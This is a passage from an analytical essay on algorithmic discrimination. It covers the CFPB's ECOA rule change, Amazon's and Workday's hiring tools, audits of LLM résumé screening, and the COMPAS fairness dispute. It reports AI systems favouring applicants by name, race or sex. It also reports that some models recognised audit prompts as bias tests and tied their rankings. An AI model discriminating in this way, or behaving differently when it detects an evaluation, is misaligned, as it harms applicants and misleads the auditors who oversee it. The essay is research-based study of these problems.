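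The CFPB bases this on ECOA's wording. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court read that phrase as referring to effects. ECOA has no similar phrase. Opponents reply that Congress passed ECOA soon after *Griggs*, and that a 1976 Senate report names the case as a guide to applying ECOA. The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives the text more weight. Two federal appeals courts have held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, although the CFPB says neither analysed the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

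The two sides also disagree about incentives. The CFPB worries that a lender afraid of liability will consider race when writing its policies, or drop a policy that would have expanded credit. Opponents say that intent is hard to prove, particularly when an AI model makes the decision. The price gaps on guaranteed mortgages support the opponents on this point, because a lender can produce them without a racial motive and has no commercial reason to look for them.

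But the change affects mortgages less than other types of credit. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, including second mortgages and home improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the 2015 ruling is based on the statute. The new credit rule matters more for car loans, credit cards, student loans and small business loans.

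The rule also limits how lenders can use special credit programmes to close a gap. ECOA allows these programmes for people who would otherwise be refused credit. For-profit lenders could previously restrict one to a particular racial group, for example, but they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A bank that wanted to help Black applicants with thin credit files would now have to base eligibility on having a thin file.

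### State law and the Earnest settlement

States can still apply a stricter standard. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college in its underwriting, and that it had failed to test its models for such effects.

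A college's default rate is like distance from work in the turnover model. It may well help predict who will repay, and a lender that uses it can meet its goal while penalizing a reliable graduate for her classmates' finances. If Earnest knew of the risk and chose not to test for it, the company in effect accepted the gap.

Student loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, so a similar case today would depend mainly on state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists Massachusetts, California and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules against lending discrimination. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Maryland wrote protections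 against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May.

### Did an unchanged model become aligned?

A car lender might use a model that rejects more Black applicants than white ones because of a neutral variable. The lender might know that another model would predict default equally well with a smaller gap, but not have made the effort to switch. Regulation B stopped supporting a claim against such a lender on July 21, although the model's decisions did not change.

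When the federal regulation changed so that the lender's model no longer conflicted with it, the model's alignment with the lender's profits stayed the same. If the lender also wanted to obey the law, the model may have come closer to the lender's goal without being retrained. The lender would then also have one less reason to search for a less discriminatory version. The change did not help the people whom the model wrongly rejected.

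The change on July 21 altered the regulation and what the CFPB would enforce, but by the CFPB's own reasoning it didn't alter what ECOA requires. The CFPB quotes the Supreme Court's statement that a statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacts it. If the CFPB has found that meaning, the model never violated ECOA, and the old regulation was wrong for almost 50 years. If the courts decide that the Act covers disparate impact, the model violated it both before and after the change.

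The courts may still decide whether the rule stands. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May, arguing that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB failed to answer serious objections. The Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the dispute as ongoing when the National Urban League filed its own suit in October.

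The rule also didn't settle what society wants. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. The commenters aren't a representative sample, but their opposition is hard to reconcile with the broad agreement that Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment requires. State statutes on credit discrimination also differ in whether they cover disparate impact, and only Mississippi has no such statute, according to NCLC. A national lender that uses one model for car loans may therefore be within the law in one state and open to a claim in another.

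## Hiring: did the employer or the developer want this result?

Lenders eventually learn whether their borrowers repay, but employers rarely get such clear evidence of how good their staff are. An employer that automates screening therefore has to define a good applicant some other way. It can give a model the records of people it chose before, or ask a language model to judge. Both methods have produced unequal results, which employers and developers have usually denied wanting.

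### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon once tried to automate part of its recruitment with a model trained on a decade of its own hiring data, from a period when it had tended to hire men. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the model favoured male applicants and marked people down for evidence that they were women, such as a reference to an all-women college. Reuters made the story public in October 2018, after Amazon had disbanded the team. It reported that Amazon's engineers had made the programs ignore some of the telltale words but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

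The bias follows from the label. In a simple version of such a tool, the label y is 1 if recruiters selected a past applicant and 0 if they didn't. Training that minimizes the average squared error pushes the score for a résumé x towards

f\*(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

the share of past applicants with that résumé whom the recruiters selected. Ability affects this number only to the extent that it affected the recruiters.

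Suppose recruiters selected 40% of capable men and 20% of equally capable women. Some of the women's résumés name a women's college, and men make up 90% of the equally capable applicants whose résumés don't. The score that best predicts the recruiters' choices is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38% for a résumé that doesn't name the college and 20% for one that does. Naming the college nearly halves the score, even though the applicants are equally capable. More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of 20% more precise.

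Some tools instead look for applicants who resemble current staff, and these can be biased even if the recruiters were fair. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. Penalizing women would not help a model predict who was hired, because the rates are equal. But a model that looks for résumés like those of the 100 people hired learns from 90 men's résumés and only 10 women's, so it may favour whatever is more common on men's.

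Amazon's tool met its written objective by copying the recruiters' decisions, and a more accurate copy would have kept the gap. If Amazon wanted the most capable staff, as employers generally say they do, those decisions were a poor stand-in for its goal, and this is an outer alignment failure. Amazon was then in the same position as Ted, the developer in Korinek and Balwit's example who wanted a fair résumé screener but trained it on biased decisions.

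One could object that a company's past choices are good evidence of what it wants. Amazon employed the recruiters and kept the people they hired. By that standard, the tool was aligned with the company's real preferences and only revealed them.

Amazon's reaction counts against this. It abandoned the tool before the press reported on it, so it wasn't responding to bad publicity, although a company that size could have anticipated it. This evidence is not conclusive, because Reuters also reported that the tool often recommended unqualified people, which would have been reason enough to drop it. Abandoning the tool also did nothing to change the recruiters' habits that it had learned.

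### Fourteen models and two sets of names

A general-purpose language model that screens résumés has no records of the employer's past choices to copy. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 of these models with a paired audit, a method economists have long used on human employers and the same kind of test as the lending experiment on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. Both candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, reading about one candidate at a time and answering only "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a phone interview.

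Only the pairs with two different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in favour of white names was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

This is slightly more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found when they sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so the difference is easier to see in the rejection rates, which were roughly 8% for white names and 10% for Black names.

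Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 other models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

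A name can change individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers about two otherwise identical candidates in 1,775 pairs, or about 7% of the total, compared with 1,396 pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer model's differences favoured each race about equally often, so they cancelled out in the average. Some of them may be random variation between runs. But an applicant who would have got an interview under another name has been treated arbitrarily, even if the same thing happened to somebody of another race.

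### Why the researchers suspect post-training

Gao and colleagues think that OpenAI's early model reproduced a preference for white applicants from its training text, and that post-training made later models overcorrect in favor of Black applicants. In their view, the models then became neutral as the methods matured. They don't explain how post-training caused the overcorrection, but one possibility is that the people rating a model's answers penalized every answer that seemed to slight Black candidates, but seldom noticed one that slighted white candidates. A model that couldn't judge exactly what equal treatment required could then avoid penalties by favoring Black candidates.

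The timing fits, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. It differs from its successors in more than post-training; for example, it learned from different text. It also may not represent its generation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 alongside other models of that period, such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4, and found that on average they were already more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men.

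Gao and colleagues also argue that a common cause is likely, because models with larger racial gaps tend to have larger sex gaps. That pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. In their published figures, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, and about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, had the largest gap in favour of Black names but a modest one in favour of women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women and no significant racial gap.

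The audit also used a single prompt, required one-word answers and switched off the reasoning that some newer models can do before answering. An employer that asks for a score out of ten, or lets the model reason first, might get a different gap. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would need to run the same audit on one model before and after post-training. Developers can do this with any of their models, and outsiders can when a company has published both versions.

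*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) adds some indirect support from Japan. The researchers rewrote 60 real résumés in the standard Japanese format and gave each one male and female names. Across five models, the versions with female names scored about 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so the models were evidently not copying Japanese employers. The researchers suggest the preference may have come from post-training by companies outside Japan, but they didn't test any model without post-training.

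Telling the models in Japanese to disregard names and gender barely reduced the effect, but removing the names eliminated almost all of it. Karvonen and Marks also found such instructions unreliable in realistic settings, though in the lending experiment one sentence removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap.

### Overcorrection, choice or accident?

"Overcorrection" implies that somebody aimed for equal treatment and overshot. If that happened, the ratings or principles used in post-training didn't reflect the developer's goal, and the reversed gap is an alignment failure of the same general kind as Amazon's. We would expect the developer to fix it once it found out. GPT-5.4-mini's neutrality is consistent with such a fix, but also with a newer model giving more weight to qualifications.

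A developer might instead have chosen the lean, perhaps to offset discrimination elsewhere, which would make it a specification success. None of these studies includes the rating guidelines or internal plans that could show this, and the results make it look unlikely for at least one company, Meta. Its Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had no significant gap, and a deliberate policy would probably have affected both.

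The lean could also be an accidental side effect of training that nobody designed with hiring in mind. This is plausible because Llama-3.1-8B is also poor at judging qualifications. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. When the two differed by one qualification, Llama-3.1-8B picked the better candidate only about two-thirds of the time, and in most of its errors across the study it chose the weaker candidate. A model this poor at judging qualifications may be swayed by anything else on the page, including a name.

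All three explanations could be true of different models. Overcorrection is the most likely explanation for a lean that appears in so many developers' models, since most developers train their models against prejudice, but nobody has shown it directly.

An employer can judge the result without knowing which explanation is right. If it wants to interview the best applicants, letting a name change the decision between two identical candidates doesn't help, whichever group benefits. Gao and colleagues consider neither direction fair. A white applicant who loses an interview because of the newer lean didn't necessarily gain from the human preference for white names, and Title VII protects applicants of every race. Both points weaken the defense that the lean offsets that preference. An employer that knows about the gap and keeps the model anyway has accepted it, even if the developer produced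 it by accident.

### Why audits disagree

Other researchers have run similar tests on language models and found gaps in both directions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that these studies used different models, applications, names and measures, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

One possible cause was the form of the question. Lukk had found in a test about charitable aid that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each request asked the model to rate a single applicant from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants.

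The reversal didn't appear. None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the average racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero and excluded gaps of one point or more in either direction. That average covers five models, so one of them could still have a larger gap. Only one of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, also appears in Gao and colleagues' audit, where it favoured Black names by 1.04 points.

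The design of the test also affected the results. In rankings, the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of race. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them all equal and, when asked afterwards what the request was for, usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. These ties don't prove racial fairness, because the models treated every set of matching applications this way.

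Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the racial comparison among applicants of varying quality. When the models were asked about these requests, only about 2% of their answers mentioned, unprompted, that the requests were tests. The researchers found no significant racial gap in these rankings. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest that Lukk had reported, but they couldn't do so for lending or triage.

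In a side experiment with reworded instructions, the racial difference in scores was 0.01 points once the researchers allowed for the two groups having been judged on different applications. Before that adjustment, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, which nearly misled the researchers.

Whether a model appears to favour men or women can depend on the task, even when the résumés stay the same. Gerszberg and colleagues asked their older models to rate candidates, decide whether to hire them and propose a salary. Most of the models favoured women in the first two tasks but offered them less pay. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to men. Someone who audited only the hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favoured women.

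A model can also treat groups equally and still be bad at choosing staff. To test how well models choose, Castleman and colleagues took 186 real job descriptions and used language models to write a résumé that met the requirements of each. They then added or removed one, two or three qualifications, so that they knew which version was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. Llama-3.3-70B, which showed no significant racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, did so in only 44% to 50% of pairs separated by one qualification, mostly because it declined to choose. It would be of little use to an employer trying to find the best applicants.

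When two candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to declare a tie. Many models picked one anyway, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. When forced to choose, they tended to pick white men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even and the pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German. These candidates were synthetic. When the researchers used real résumés from Reddit, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on average.

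| Audit | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Accept or reject one candidate | The 2023 model favoured white and male names; later models favoured Black and female names or showed no gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, accept or rank candidates | No significant gap by race or sex; list order mattered |
| Castleman and colleagues | Choose the better of two candidates | Frequent errors on close calls; white men often chosen least |
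| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score a Japanese résumé | Women scored slightly higher |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Rate, hire and set a salary | Women hired more often but mostly offered less |

These results come from different models and address different questions, so they don't cancel out. Employers can learn most from an audit that uses their own model, prompt and type of decision, hides the comparison from the model, and checks whether the model picks qualified people at all.

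### Mobley v. Workday

Employers usually buy their screening tools, and the best-known American lawsuit over such tools is against a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring software and was rejected every time. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections allegedly arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had reviewed the application. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so it could have revealed his race.

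The plaintiffs allege something close to what went wrong at Amazon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) summarizes their claim that one Workday tool can detect which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommend fewer people from them. They also say that its algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees, which would mean the tool looks for applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this and told the court that the tool merely connects employers to other companies' AI features, but it offered no evidence at that stage.

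The order also describes Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If it works as described, it doesn't copy past hiring decisions. It could still put older applicants at a disadvantage if, say, employers list software that mostly recent graduates have learned to use. Whether that disadvantage was acceptable would depend on whether the job needed the software.

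Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at qualifications and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if this is true, the tools could discriminate through proxies. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing notes that addresses, schools and past employers allow good guesses about race, age and sex.

### A lawsuit without proof of intent

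Mobley originally claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. In July 2024 the court dismissed the intentional claims because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, as Law and the Workplace (2024) reported. The court did not decide whether Workday had that intention.

The disparate-impact claims went ahead because they don't require intent. The court's 2025 order lists what applicants must show under the federal age discrimination law, and none of it concerns why Workday built its tools as it did. An Amazon-style tool that nobody wanted to be biased could therefore lead to liability, and so could a tool whose maker knew about the gap and accepted it. The 2026 credit rule removed disparate-impact claims from the federal lending regulation.

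Workday also argues that its customers make the decisions. The court found it plausible that the customers had delegated part of that decision-making to Workday. Mobley alleges that the software goes beyond applying the employer's criteria and is "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. If the applicants prove this, Workday can't escape responsibility just by saying it served its customers' goals.

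In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to bring the age claim together. The standard at this stage is low, and the approval only let other applicants receive notice of the case and join it. Lin accepted that the central question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, could be answered for all the applicants at once.

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

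Workday then argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this on March 6, 2026. She dismissed some claims under California law, along with the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint didn't explain how the software had discriminated against her. The plaintiffs' amended complaint alleged that the tools used signs such as gaps in employment and medical leave, which often go with these conditions, as HR Dive (2026) reported.

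Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that on June 22 Lin let the California claims and the claim about disability proxies proceed, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Two weeks later Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on age claims.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far concern which claims the law allows and whether the allegations are specific enough.

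They also leave open what Workday knew. The company said in June that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. Earlier that month, a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may have good legal reasons to keep the data private, but the results would be among the best evidence of whether it found a gap and what it did next. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether any gap would be an accident or one Workday had accepted.

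In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, since each employer decides whether to switch them on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on applicants' ages and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

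Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe being rejected or ignored in the same way by 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it is a weak test. The plaintiffs joined the case because employers kept turning them down, so we can't tell from their experiences whether the features raised the rejection rate for older people. A better test would compare older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after those employers switched the features on, but that would require the age data that the expert lacked.

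Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will consider whether the applicants can sue as a group, which is a separate question from whether the software treated them unfairly.

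## Recidivism: can any objective avoid the disparity?

An employer that wants a fairer screening tool can look for a better label than its recruiters' old decisions, but courts have less choice. Many American courts use software to predict recidivism, which means committing another crime after an arrest or conviction. Since 2016, researchers have disagreed about whether any objective for this software could treat Black and white defendants equally, a question that can be partly answered with arithmetic.

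### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a scoring tool made by Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrived at the jail. The software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10, and labelled 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

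The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters counted people as recidivists if they had a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and some minor violations. They combined the medium and high labels into one, "higher risk". These were the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the main comparison:

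| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

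Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for each group. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge had little reason to interpret the label differently by race. ProPublica had also reported a figure of about 60% for both groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the research institute where Bechtel worked.

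Both sides had calculated correctly. ProPublica grouped people by whether they were recorded as reoffending and compared their risk labels, while Northpointe grouped them by risk label and compared their recorded reoffending rates.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in the data. ProPublica had left out people it couldn't follow for two years, except some who had already reoffended. The mistake raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and inflated the share of higher-risk labels that proved correct, but it had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica had criticized.

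### Four measures of fairness

The dispute involves four measures:

- **The false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.
- **The false negative rate (FNR)** is the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool labels low risk.
- **Predictive parity** means that the same share of each group's high-risk people reoffend. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV).
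- **Calibration** means that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

A calibrated tool can lack predictive parity, because calibration compares the groups at every score, whereas predictive parity compares everyone above a single cut-off. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people who score 5 reoffend, as do 80% of those who score 9. If one group's high-risk people mostly score 9 and the other's mostly score 5, the high-risk label will be right more often for the first group.

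### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out how these measures constrain one another. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. The tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. By the definition of PPV, each correct high-risk label comes with an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

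FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPRs) have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and the tool labels 300 of them high risk. Since four in ten high-risk labels are wrong, it also labels 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend high risk, an FPR of 40%. In group B, 300 people reoffend. The tool labels 180 of them high risk, along with 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, so the FPR is 17%.

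In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable as long as a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained when only scores above 7 counted as "higher risk", a stricter cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low.

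*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result about three conditions on scores that express a probability. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% probability of reoffending do reoffend, and likewise for every other probability. Balance for the negative class requires the average score of people who don't reoffend to be the same in both groups. Balance for the positive class requires the same for people who do.

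Their theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates. A score can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. Equal base rates make a fair score possible but not necessarily useful, since one way to meet the conditions is to give everybody the same score. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

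### Which inequality to choose

Under the theorem, a court or developer has to choose which measure will differ between the groups. If the court kept the PPVs equal, it could lower the false positive rate for Black defendants by labelling fewer of them high risk. Chouldechova calculated that matching the white rate in Broward this way would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

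The court could instead let the PPVs differ, which Chouldechova thinks may sometimes be preferable. Suppose a tool has an FPR of 25% and an FNR of 40% in both of the invented groups. A high-risk label is then right 71% of the time in group A but only 51% of the time in group B. If the court detains everyone with that label, it detains people in group B on weaker evidence. One way to equalize the error rates is to use a different cut-off for each race, but that is disparate treatment.

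The theorem rules out full equality, but a more accurate tool can still narrow the gap. If the tool in the first example had a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, its false positive rates would be 10% and 4%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 23 percentage points to about 6 with the same base rates. COMPAS had room to improve. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the tool ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe's own study had cited as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy.

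A false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial reasons, and the tool correctly labels them all low risk. The 200 false positives now come from 1,000 people who don't reoffend, so the rate falls from 40% to 20%. The tool appears fairer because the police have arrested harmless people, but the 200 people it mislabelled are no better off.

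So a gap in false positive rates can't prove by itself that a tool is faulty or that someone meant to discriminate. It still shows which group is wrongly labelled higher-risk more often. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people who don't reoffend have done nothing to earn higher scores than similar people in another group. The gap in Broward was larger than the defendants' records could explain. Among those with no new arrest, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk label. Chouldechova found that their odds were still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge.

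### Arrests and offences

The base rates of 51% and 39% measure arrests, but courts want to know about crimes. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. Some people ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have committed crimes that police never traced to them.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 300 commit one more crime. If 80% of group A's crimes and 50% of group B's lead to an arrest, the recorded recidivism rates will be 24% and 15%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate group A as more dangerous, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

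Even a model that perfectly predicted who would be arrested would not solve this problem. It would label 240 people in group A and 150 in group B high risk. Checked against arrest records, it would have no false positives or false negatives, so it would pass every fairness test described above. Yet it would miss 20% of the people who reoffend in group A and 50% of those in group B.

Critics of risk scores often assume that arrest records exaggerate offending by Black people. There is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by looking for them. Some researchers have therefore tested risk scores against arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

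Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked whether arrests for violent crime are a more reliable label. They used police reports of about 3.5 million violent crimes in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each crime had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the crimes with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

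| Crime | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis had about half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

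Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or people in Black neighbourhoods may trust the police less and be less willing to help them. In most of the crimes studied, the victim and offender were of the same race, so under either explanation, crimes against Black victims less often lead to an arrest.

The study covers only crimes that police knew about, and some departments may not have reported cases that ended without an arrest. It also measures the chance of an arrest for each crime, whereas a recidivism label records whether someone has at least one arrest within a set period. At the robbery rates above, and assuming that arrests are independent, a person who commits five robberies has an 89% chance of at least one arrest if white and a 65% chance if Black. The relative gap is smaller than for a single robbery,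 so the label is less distorted for persistent offenders.

These results complicate the case against COMPAS. Its main score predicts any new misdemeanor or felony. For drug offences, arrests probably overstate the risk from Black defendants compared with white defendants, but for assault and robbery they may understate it. Arrest records alone can't show which effect is larger.

Courts want to predict crimes whether or not the police solve them, but a label that includes unsolved crimes is hard to build. In the invented example, dividing each group's recorded rate by its arrest rate gives the true 30%. Real arrest rates vary by crime and place, and when Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of race, the result changed direction depending on which crimes they included. They concluded that they could not correct the label with their data.

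### What courts wanted the score for

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether they will return to court and whether they will hurt anyone in the meantime. The main COMPAS score instead predicts recidivism over two years, although the judge's decision lasts only until the trial, and it counts minor offences as well as serious ones. Northpointe also produced a score for violent crime, but only 20% of its predictions of violence proved correct. ProPublica didn't test a third score, which predicted failure to appear in court, a more reliable label.

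A score also doesn't determine how much risk justifies jail. Suppose releasing someone who reoffends is k times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't have. Detention then does less harm than release when the risk is above 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to more than 15, which imply cut-offs of about 28% and 6%. A court that used the lower cut-off would detain many people who were very unlikely to reoffend, and the court, not the software, would be responsible for that.

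The consequences of a false positive depend on how the court uses the label. Chouldechova considers a policy in which a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average punishment between two groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a higher-risk label in Broward had added 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would have spent about 6.5 more days there on average than white defendants with no new arrest (30 × (0.45 − 0.23)).

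The US federal courts use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to help probation officers decide how closely to supervise people after their release. It is meant to reduce the risk of reoffending, so a high score may bring extra help. Giving that help to someone who doesn't need it wastes some of an officer's time but doesn't send anyone to jail. The theorem doesn't require a court to detain people with high scores, so a court in Broward could also have responded with supervision or a reminder about the next hearing.

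Judges may also combine a score with goals that its makers left out. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but there was no robust evidence that recidivism fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whose age raises their scores because youth predicts reoffending. This leniency would count as a mistake if reducing recidivism were the only goal, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy.

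### Was the disparity intended?

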